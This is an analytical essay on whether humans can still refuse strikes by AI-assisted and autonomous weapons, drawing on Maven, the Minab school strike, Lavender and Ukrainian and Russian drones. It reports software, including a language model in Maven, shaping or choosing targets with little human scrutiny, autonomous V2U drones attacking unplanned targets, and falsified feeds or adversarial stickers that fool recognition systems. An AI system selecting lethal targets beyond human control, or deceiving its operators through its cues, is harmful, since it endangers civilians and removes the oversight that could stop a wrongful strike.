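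Some cases fall in between, such as infantry storming a trench, where the defenders may die within minutes unless someone or something fires. A veto is easier to justify there than for a list of suspects, especially if the defenders know that nobody else is in front of them. But attackers can be wounded or raise their hands, and the supervisor would have to notice this in time to stop the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would handle such differences with if-then rules, under which the weapon's mission, the place and the way it performs its task determine which of Sharkey's levels the law requires. This is more practical than a single verdict on the veto, but somebody has to decide which rule applies, and a government could claim the trench rule against a march on the presidential palace by calling the march an armed assault.

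Deveraux (2026) raises a different objection in a monograph for the US Army War College, arguing that policy should define appropriate human judgement throughout the process and not fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. The Patriot case supports part of this, because better training and narrower criteria for what counted as a missile might have done more to protect the Tornado than another abort button. But good judgement before activation helps prevent a coup only if the people who activate the weapon are not part of the plot.

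*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defences would be exempt. Five seconds is too little time to question an order. The waiver is a larger problem, since a commander who wanted to avoid a refusal could use it. A minimum window also does not by itself determine whether an operator who freezes has stopped the strike or allowed it, because that depends on whether the weapon fires or holds fire when the time runs out.

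## Operators who see what software selects for them

An operator who must approve each strike can prevent one by doing nothing, but he needs a reason to hold back. Whether he finds that reason increasingly depends on software that filters and labels what he sees.

### How software shapes a strike before the operator acts

Suppose a drone has circled a town for ten hours. Nobody has time to watch all the video, so software searches it for weapons, vehicles and people, draws labelled boxes around them, and sends an analyst a few minutes of footage. The software may also compare one man's movements with older intelligence, give him a score and put him on a ranked list. When an operator first sees him, he already has a coloured box around him and is fourteenth on the list.

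A target cue is anything in the software's output that directs an operator to look at something or strike it, including the box, the label, the score and the place on the list. CIGI's *AI at War* describes a similar sequence in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme. Maven can pick out armed people in huge volumes of drone video, match their movements to earlier intelligence and potentially rank one of them as a high-value target.

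*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, explains that a vision AI system classifies an object only if the object is in its digital library. If the library contains "building" but not "school", the operator of a drone above a school sees a box marked "building", which is accurate but leaves out the fact that would have made him stop.

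A longer list of targets can also weaken restraint, even when every target on it is lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky fears that this restraint will shrink as the lists grow, though he says his argument is theoretical.

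### Wrong cues, missing context and falsified feeds

If software labels a camera as a rifle, the operator may catch the mistake by looking at the picture. Missing context is harder to notice. If nothing on the screen shows that a building became a school years ago, the operator can't learn this by looking more carefully, even if the video is genuine and the labels are correct.

A falsified feed is one that someone has altered to change what the operator does. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that changes too small for a person to see can make recognition software misclassify an image, and that small stickers on a stop sign can fool a self-driving car. An operator could still notice that the label did not fit the picture. An insider has simpler methods, such as editing a database to list an opposition party's office as a militia headquarters. There seems to be no public case of anyone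 tricking a drone crew into a strike with a falsified feed.

Missing context or a falsified feed can keep operators from refusing a strike they would otherwise refuse. Suppose a crew who would never fire on a political meeting are shown the building where one is being held, with a high score and a file that describes it as an insurgent command post. They approve the strike in good faith. They had a working control and the courage to refuse, but no real chance to do so, because they did not know what they were attacking.

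Commanders could always lie to their crews, but software may make the lies easier to maintain. Clive Robinson recalls working with analysts when people handled every stage of intelligence. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), he writes that enough information used to leak through to make an analyst cautious. Software can withhold information without the analyst knowing. A false entry in a shared database also reaches every crew at once, so the liar doesn't have to brief each one in person. But more people can see the entry, and one of them may know the building it describes and recognize the lie.

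### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a machine's advice could make people abandon their own judgement. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random and contradicted them half the time. They could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself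 as fallible.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

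There were only two possible answers, so the robot's objection was right only when the participant had been wrong. In the first experiment, its objections were wrong about 72 percent of the time, yet participants accepted more than half of them. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to reproduce real target identification. The symbol had disappeared, so participants could not check the robot's opinion against it, and their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 out of 100. The experiments also did not include a human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred less to a person.

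In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave people evidence they could check. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

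On the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it had not, while testing made little difference to the public.

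The cadets used the advice with better judgement, possibly because of their training, but they also knew more about AI than the public sample and took the survey three years later. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials, although some who did so may simply have been confident in their first answer. The experiment did not test errors of omission, which are the most relevant to missing context.

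Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had trainee Australian officers play a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. Actors on video approached the gunner's comrades with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The screen showed a correct label, a wrong label or none. Fifty-four trainees watched clear video, and another 27 watched a darker, blurred version.

The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision, but the object a person was holding could matter far more. In one scene on clear video, with a wrong label on the screen, the trainees had an estimated 94 percent chance of deciding correctly when a person in uniform held a rifle. When the same person held an oddly shaped camera, the estimate was 32 percent, meaning the trainees would have shot that person about two times in three.

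Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. A companion article from the Australian Army Research Centre suggests that people may sometimes ignore such a tool's output. However, the study was small, and in one blurred scene the estimated rate of correct decisions differed by about 18 percentage points between a wrong label and no label, yet even that gap was not statistically significant.

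In the largest experiment, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross had 2,015 Israeli military personnel use a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many bystanders might die. This reluctance to trust a machine is called algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too heavily on a single study. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the soldiers would have been as careful if nobody had been studying them.

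The gap between human and machine advice disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the basis for each recommendation. That is good news if the details are true, but the study did not test whether invented details have the same effect. If they do, adding them to a falsified target file could make it more convincing.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because people deferred most in Holbrook's experiments, where they could not check the advice, and much less when the evidence was in front of them. A drone pilot can try to check whether a man is carrying a rifle, but can't see who owns a building or whether the person who ordered the strike was authorized to, and would need to know both to decide whether to refuse an illegal order.

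### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. In February 2024, after hitting more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, the US military publicly said for the first time that Maven's image recognition had helped find targets for particular strikes, according to Airwars. By March 2026 every American regional command was using Maven, and the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding, according to a memo described in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

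The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. That is about 340 a day, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a map.

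Accounts differ on what the software did. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

The evidence is clearer that Maven reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 could not have stopped a strike, but any of them might have known something the others did not.

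Maven's accuracy during the war is unknown. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures may not reflect the accuracy of the version in use two years later.

### The Minab school strike

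On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The case is more about the people who compile and approve target lists than about drone operators, but those people also depended on what their systems showed them.

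The best-established facts come from images that anyone can examine. According to the New York Times analysis in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the school was once part of a neighbouring military base and was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

Good evidence also supports American responsibility. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault. Videos and satellite images suggested the same. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility.

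The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by October 23, and most accounts of how the mistake happened come from unnamed officials. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) summarised American reports that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. An analyst had reportedly noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

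If that account is right, some staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was sound, which is an error of omission. But CNN's sources said that the targeting platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts conflict unless the alerts concerned the age of the files and the staff expected Maven to catch specific contradictions.

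Accounts also conflict on whether AI chose the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes. But officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

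In October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the software may still have contributed to the mistake. Semafor notes that people checking the target against old information, without comparing older and newer satellite photos, had little reason to question whether the site was military. If so, people with the power to refuse approved an attack on a school because nothing in front of them showed that it was a school. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

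### How long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's targets

Israel used Lavender in Gaza to search large databases for suspected combatants and recommend targets. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by one of Schneier's readers, reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 people in the early weeks of the campaign. The main dispute is over press reports that approvals took about 20 seconds.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could work through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending ten minutes on each would take more than 6,000 hours. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a name belongs to a man, but it is hardly enough to examine why the software connected him to an armed group.

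Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They believe Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, describes the Israeli military's principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, though it also lists automation bias as a challenge. The principle doesn't specify how long a commander must spend on the decision, so the military could have followed it even if the reported 20 seconds is accurate.

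If Kahn and colleagues are right, an important decision came before any officer looked at a name. If commanders lower the confidence required from 90 to 70 percent, for example, more names reach the officer and more of them are wrong, but each entry may look much like earlier ones. The officer can't object to the threshold unless he can see it and what it implies.

### When a good cue leads to a refusal

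Software can also show an operator someone he would have missed. Khan, in her investigation of the American air war, describes a strike in which an apparent "object" turned out to be a child, who was killed. Software that labeled the object as a child might have stopped the strike.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who had first identified the target as civilian were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified it as an enemy. The robot's advice was therefore more likely to dissuade people from killing than to persuade them to kill. The Israeli personnel were also warier of the software's recommendations when the expected harm to civilians was high, so an accurate estimate of that harm could give an operator a reason to hold fire.

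Crootof, a legal scholar writing in Lawfare, argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, and lacks only the institutional commitment. There is also a commercial interest in protecting civilians, which Palantir was emphasising by November 2026, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

A good cue helps only if people believe it. Correct labels did not significantly help the Australian trainees, and officials reportedly ignored the alerts before Minab. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

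Good cues are most useful when the commander wants to spare civilians. A commander plotting a coup could switch off the civilian labels or have the software mark protesters as combatants. Crews would be harder to deceive if they could check a target against sources their commanders do not control. Commercial satellite images contained evidence that the Minab site had become a school. With a few minutes and an ordinary map, a crew might discover that a building labeled a "command post" on their screen was a parliament.

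## Jamming and the move to onboard terminal guidance

An operator can check or refuse a target only while the link to the drone works. Both armies in Ukraine try to break that link, and their success is the main practical argument for letting drones finish an attack by themselves.

### How jamming breaks a link

A radio-controlled drone receives commands and sends video on separate signals. Jamming blocks a signal with strong radio noise on the same frequency. The noise has to overpower the commands at the drone or the video at the pilot's receiver, so a jammer can block one and leave the other working. Noise on the satellite-navigation frequencies can also make the drone lose track of its position.

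A drone is most exposed to jamming in the last few hundred metres of its flight, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's own transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals at equal strength. When the drone is 200 metres from the tank, the pilot is 49 times as far away as the jammer, and the noise arrives about 2,400 times as strong as the commands.

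CSIS reported in March 2025 that Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. Other jammers, which run on large generators, cover much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers sometimes bring down Ukrainian drones. Even with no jammer nearby, a diving drone can lose its connection to the pilot when it gets low enough for hills and buildings to block the signal. The pilot has to follow a moving target most closely during this dive, often on delayed video.

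### From the pilot's mark to the impact

With terminal guidance, the pilot can choose the target before the drone comes within the jammer's reach. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, which drone makers called one of the most widely used targeting systems:

1. Before the flight, the pilot enters a PIN code, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting software.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by video. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
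3. The pilot finds a target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks the software onto it.
4. The software tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone towards it.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections. If it has gone, the drone continues alone.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $50 to $100 that does much the same. The pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

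Once a drone has locked on to its target and lost its link, nobody can call it off for the rest of its flight, which can last from a few seconds to a few minutes. The Fourth Law's module steers an FPV drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites Le Monde. At 60 kilometres an hour, that takes 24 to 30 seconds. The Hornet, a larger American-made drone, locks on from an average of 300 to 500 metres and can dive at 200 kilometres an hour, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). At that speed, it covers the distance in five to nine seconds. CSIS describes a module from the company ZIR that locks on from one kilometre and works alone at up to three kilometres, a distance that would take three minutes at the FPV drone's speed.

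Even a few seconds can matter, because the camera shows the target more clearly as the drone gets closer. From 500 metres, on the grainy analogue video that many FPV drones still use, a pilot may see only a van. From 50 metres he might see a red cross on its side, but by then he may no longer be able to turn the drone away.

### The argument for moving the decision aboard

The case for going beyond terminal guidance has three premises and a conclusion:

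1. The enemy will cut the link.
2. Other remedies fall short.
3. Onboard guidance restores the accuracy that jamming destroys.
4. So the decision to strike has to move into the drone.

RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, argues that AI guidance makes drones immune to jamming because they no longer need a link. That is true of the final approach, but an operator who picks targets from video needs a link until he has marked the target.

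The evidence for the first premise is strong near the front. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025, found ordinary FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. By November 2025, jammers were everywhere along the front, according to Pavlov and Hunder (2025) in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

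Jamming seems to matter less farther behind the front line. Ukraine's First Corps Azov hunts Russian supply lorries up to 250 kilometres away. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) reports a corps officer's estimate that electronic warfare makes up only about 10 percent of the effort to stop drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns, against which onboard guidance would do little.

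### Fibre-optic drones

A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio link to jam, so its pilot can turn it away until the moment of impact. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, cites people with experience of the war who say that such drones can fly down stairwells and into basements, where radio control fails. Crews also land them and wait for a target to appear.

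Russian fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable during seven months of fighting, according to the Atlantic Council. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles there than Russia did and withdrew in March 2025.

The main limit of fibre-optic drones is range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that most units flew them 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026. Molloy writes that some have since reached 40 to 50 kilometres, and that Russia is reportedly extending the range to 65. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for explosives. The cable can also snag on trees. In overgrown parts of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

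Cost used to be a serious obstacle to fibre-optic drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that when his company built its first one in 2022, a spool of just 500 metres cost $1,000. Production has since grown greatly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* says those deliveries took under four months, despite sharp swings in component prices. Quality is less certain. One commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit's vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

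Estimates of the share of drones that used fibre-optic cables in 2026 range from 15 to 90 percent, largely because they count different things. In January, a Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that these drones made up no more than 15 percent of those along the entire front. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gave 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia. In May, a Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026) said that 90 percent of the drones Russia used for attacks in his part of the Kharkiv region were fibre-optic. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reported that by September, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. None of these figures gives the current share across both armies, but some forces rely on cables for most of their drones.

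All mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, carry basic image-tracking software, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Bondar explains that this software resists jamming about as well as a cable does, without the weight of a spool. Yet Russian forces stepped up their use of Molniyas on cables in November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), so they evidently still saw some advantage in keeping the pilot connected.

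### Other frequencies, relays and satellites

Beyond the reach of a cable, crews can try to keep a radio link working. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and some digital links hopped rapidly between frequencies. Molloy found that jammers along the front could not cover the whole range, but the Azov officer said that frequencies that work today may be useless in a month.

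Crews can also attack the jammer. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a drone to destroy the jamming station before the others followed. A relay drone hovering high up can carry the signal over a hill, though CSIS warns that relays are not always available or reliable. Some drones carry SIM cards and connect through Ukrainian mobile phone networks.

The Hornet combines several of these methods. Forces News reports that it crosses the front by comparing the ground below with stored maps, and transmits only when it is far behind Russian lines. Shumlianskyi writes that its control channel uses the same frequency bands as many Russian radios, so Russian troops who jam it may also jam their own units. It can also use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The drone can therefore fly through the worst of the jamming without a pilot, and an operator can choose the target once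 it is through.

A satellite link reaches much farther than a cable, but the company that runs the satellites can refuse to provide it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that he had turned down an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because the obvious purpose was to sink Russian warships. Altman asked the Azov officer whether his unit had needed SpaceX's permission to put Starlink on its strike drones. The officer said that was a question for the government and stressed that Starlink was only one of the links his unit used.

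The satellite company can therefore also refuse to support a strike, but only crudely. It can cut off a terminal or a region, but it doesn't see the target or know who gave the order. During a coup, it could stop the plotters' drones or, if its owner sided with the plotters, the drones defending the government. An army has good reason to dislike this dependence, and drones that chose their own targets would not need the company's satellites to strike.

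### How much accuracy guidance restores

CSIS reported in March 2025 that guidance software raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The study relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and drone makers, some of whom sell the software, and not on a controlled test. CSIS also reported that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This roughly matches the percentages, since a crew with a 12 percent success rate needs about eight drones for each hit.

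The comparison overstates how much the software would help an expert pilot. According to CSIS, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent would multiply their success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. Much of the overall gain probably comes from making up for inexperience. The software also shortens training and helps with moving targets and hilly ground, and CSIS doesn't separate out how much of the gain comes from defeating jamming. Success here means that the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is weakest.

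Most later figures on accuracy come from people with an interest in them. The Fourth Law's chief executive told UNITED24 Media that the company's module made strikes two to four times as effective for 10 percent more money. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches all hit their targets, but a sample that small is compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 70 percent.

Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, said that AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. This figure measures use, not accuracy. The ministry and Brave1 have also run large trials in which each FPV drone had to fly two kilometres and lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away.

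Citing a single defence source, Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. RSIS cites analysts' assessment that drones in the Hornet's class made 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. The two figures can't be combined into a hit rate, because they cover different months and analysts can count only the strikes they find evidence of.

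Shumlianskyi also mentions Hornets that missed because the software did not allow for small obstacles. Footage of a strike by a Russian Lancet, a more expensive attack drone, seemed to show AI guidance, but Ukrainian specialists who studied it told CSIS researchers that the flight path looked more like that of a human pilot, according to Bondar.

Guidance probably helps, as stated in the third premise, and perhaps a great deal, but there appears to be no independent measurement from 2026 of how much.

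### From guidance to selection

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because terminal guidance lets a person decide whether to strike before the link fails. A portable jammer reaches 200 to 300 metres, and a pilot can often lock onto a target from farther away. When Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators still selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, although the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

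Onboard terminal guidance removes the pilot's chance to abort late in the attack. A pilot who objects to the order itself loses little, because he can still decline to mark a target. The loss is greater for a pilot whose commanders have lied to him and who might have recognised the truth on the final approach.

If the target is a building, people can choose it before take-off, so they need no link to make the decision. CSIS describes Ukrainian long-range drones that follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints through a 60-kilometre belt of jamming along the border. An operator of one of them, the Lyutyi, said he usually receives a 15-to-20-page file on the target and the mission beforehand.

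Jamming creates a need for onboard selection only when the target moves and is beyond the reach of a cable, and no radio or satellite link lasts long enough for a person to mark it. Wide-area jamming can produce those conditions, so the need does arise, but in a much narrower set of cases than the argument implies.

In practice, guidance software can end up selecting the target. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that his system had been trained on images of cars and motorcycles. If he set a point while two or three kilometres from a car, the software would adjust to the car. At that distance a vehicle may be only a speck, so if two are close together, the software may choose between them. The Molniya's simpler software doesn't recognise types of vehicle and just follows a moving object that stands out from its background.

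### The V2U and the Hornet

Russia's V2U goes furthest towards removing the operator. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that its key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The same month, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine-learning software still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, so this ability would have made the V2U exceptional.

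The strongest evidence comes from V2U wreckage. Bondar writes that the drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have connected, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication. The later drones therefore had no control link to jam, and nobody could call them off after launch.

Bondar also describes a reported incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. The incident is weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because the V2Us recovered that summer still had modems. According to Calibre Defence, Ukrainian intelligence indicated that an operator could also fly the V2U like an FPV drone. Calibre Defence doubts that the software could reliably identify military transport, since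 both armies use many civilian vehicles.

Jamming gave Russia a reason to remove the modem, but Russia had other options. The V2U's estimated range is 40 to 60 kilometres. In 2025, Russian cables in the Kharkiv region were 20 or 30 kilometres long, according to Gwara Media, too short to replace the radio link. By May 2026 they had reached 50 kilometres. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres with an operator still choosing its target.

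When a Hornet finds possible targets, its software highlights and ranks them, and an operator approves one, according to a BILD report cited by UNITED24 Media. Shumlianskyi gives a similar account. But the Azov officer said that drones of this kind can also recognise and attack a target without an operator. His unit's policy is that only the operator decides, which fits Ukraine's position that a human must make any decision to strike. Rozouvan's source doesn't say in how many of the 10,000 cases a person chose the target.

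A source close to the Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, told Janes (2026) that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement, and that it deliberately built its smaller Bumblebee drone not to be fully autonomous. If the same is true of the Hornet, that is hard to reconcile with the Azov officer's account. Ukrainian units modify their Hornets themselves, but the changes the officer described were to the engine and communications, not the targeting software.

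| Drone | Who picks the target | Last point at which a person can stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone on a cable | Pilot | Just before impact |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Lock-on, or later if the link holds |
| Hornet, under Azov's policy | Operator, from the software's suggestions | Lock-on, or later if the link holds |
| Hornet, with the operator left out | Software | Launch, or later if somebody is watching and the link holds |
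| V2U without a modem | Software | Launch |

An operator could refuse a V2U strike only if Russia put a communication link back into the drone. If the Azov officer is right about the Hornet, a commander could remove its operator's power to refuse simply by dropping the policy, as with Anduril's Altius.

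## Delay in the link and the speed of fighting

Even when nobody jams it, a link takes time to carry video to the operator and commands back to the drone, a delay called latency. Some fights are also too fast for people, such as when an operator has six seconds to look, think and act. A better link can reduce latency, but it doesn't solve this second problem.

### How long the signal takes

The satellites that have traditionally connected a Reaper to its crew are geostationary, meaning that they circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same point on the equator. They are about 35,800 kilometres up. A signal has to climb to the satellite and come down again, a distance of at least 71,600 kilometres, and radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second:

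71,600 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.24 seconds

The video takes almost a quarter of a second to reach the crew, and their command takes just as long to reach the aircraft. Their response to an event therefore cannot take effect until almost half a second after it happens.

Equipment on the ground adds more delay. Campo describes a cable several thousand miles long between the control station in the United States and the satellite antenna. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cover 8,000 kilometres of glass fibre, so the cable adds less delay than the computers that compress, encrypt and relay the video. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) puts the typical delay at 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way, or 0.5 to 2 seconds for the round trip.

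Low-orbit satellites remove most of this delay. Starlink's are about 550 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly four milliseconds to go up and back down. Starlink reports a median latency of 25.7 milliseconds for American customers at peak hours. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, puts it at around 50 milliseconds, compared with more than 670 for two geostationary internet services in early 2026. Those figures are for internet connections, and a drone's camera and video software add their own delay. But the Reaper's maker, GA-ASI, has tested an aircraft with a low-orbit control link, and early results showed much lower latency, according to its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*.

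A car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) shows what the delay means for a strike.

| Total delay | Kind of link | Distance the car moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | Low-orbit internet connection | 0.75 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | Fast geostationary control link | 7.5 metres |
| 1.5 seconds | Slower geostationary control link | 22.5 metres |
| 2 seconds | Slowest in Thirtyacre's range | 30 metres |

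Even if the operator reacts instantly, a delay of 1.5 seconds means the car travels 22.5 metres before a command arrives, which could take it from an empty road to a bus stop.

A link can also be slow because it carries too little data. Pultarova reports in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that Ukrainian ground robots on Starlink sometimes get only 10 megabits a second, and the poor video limits them to about 10 kilometres an hour. They can take two hours to cross the 20-kilometre zone where enemy drones hunt them. Ukrainian engineers have responded by raising radio repeaters on tethered drones, which keeps the operator in control.

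### Automating the flying and keeping the decision

A Reaper's crew feel the delay most when landing. A gust tips the wing, the pilot corrects it a second late, sees no result, corrects again, and overshoots. Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Predators and other drones to find out how much delay an operator could cope with, according to Milliman, in *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing in latency testing*. A Predator pilot quoted by the U.S. Air Force called the delay "not optimal" for take-off and recovery, so the crew near the runway did both.

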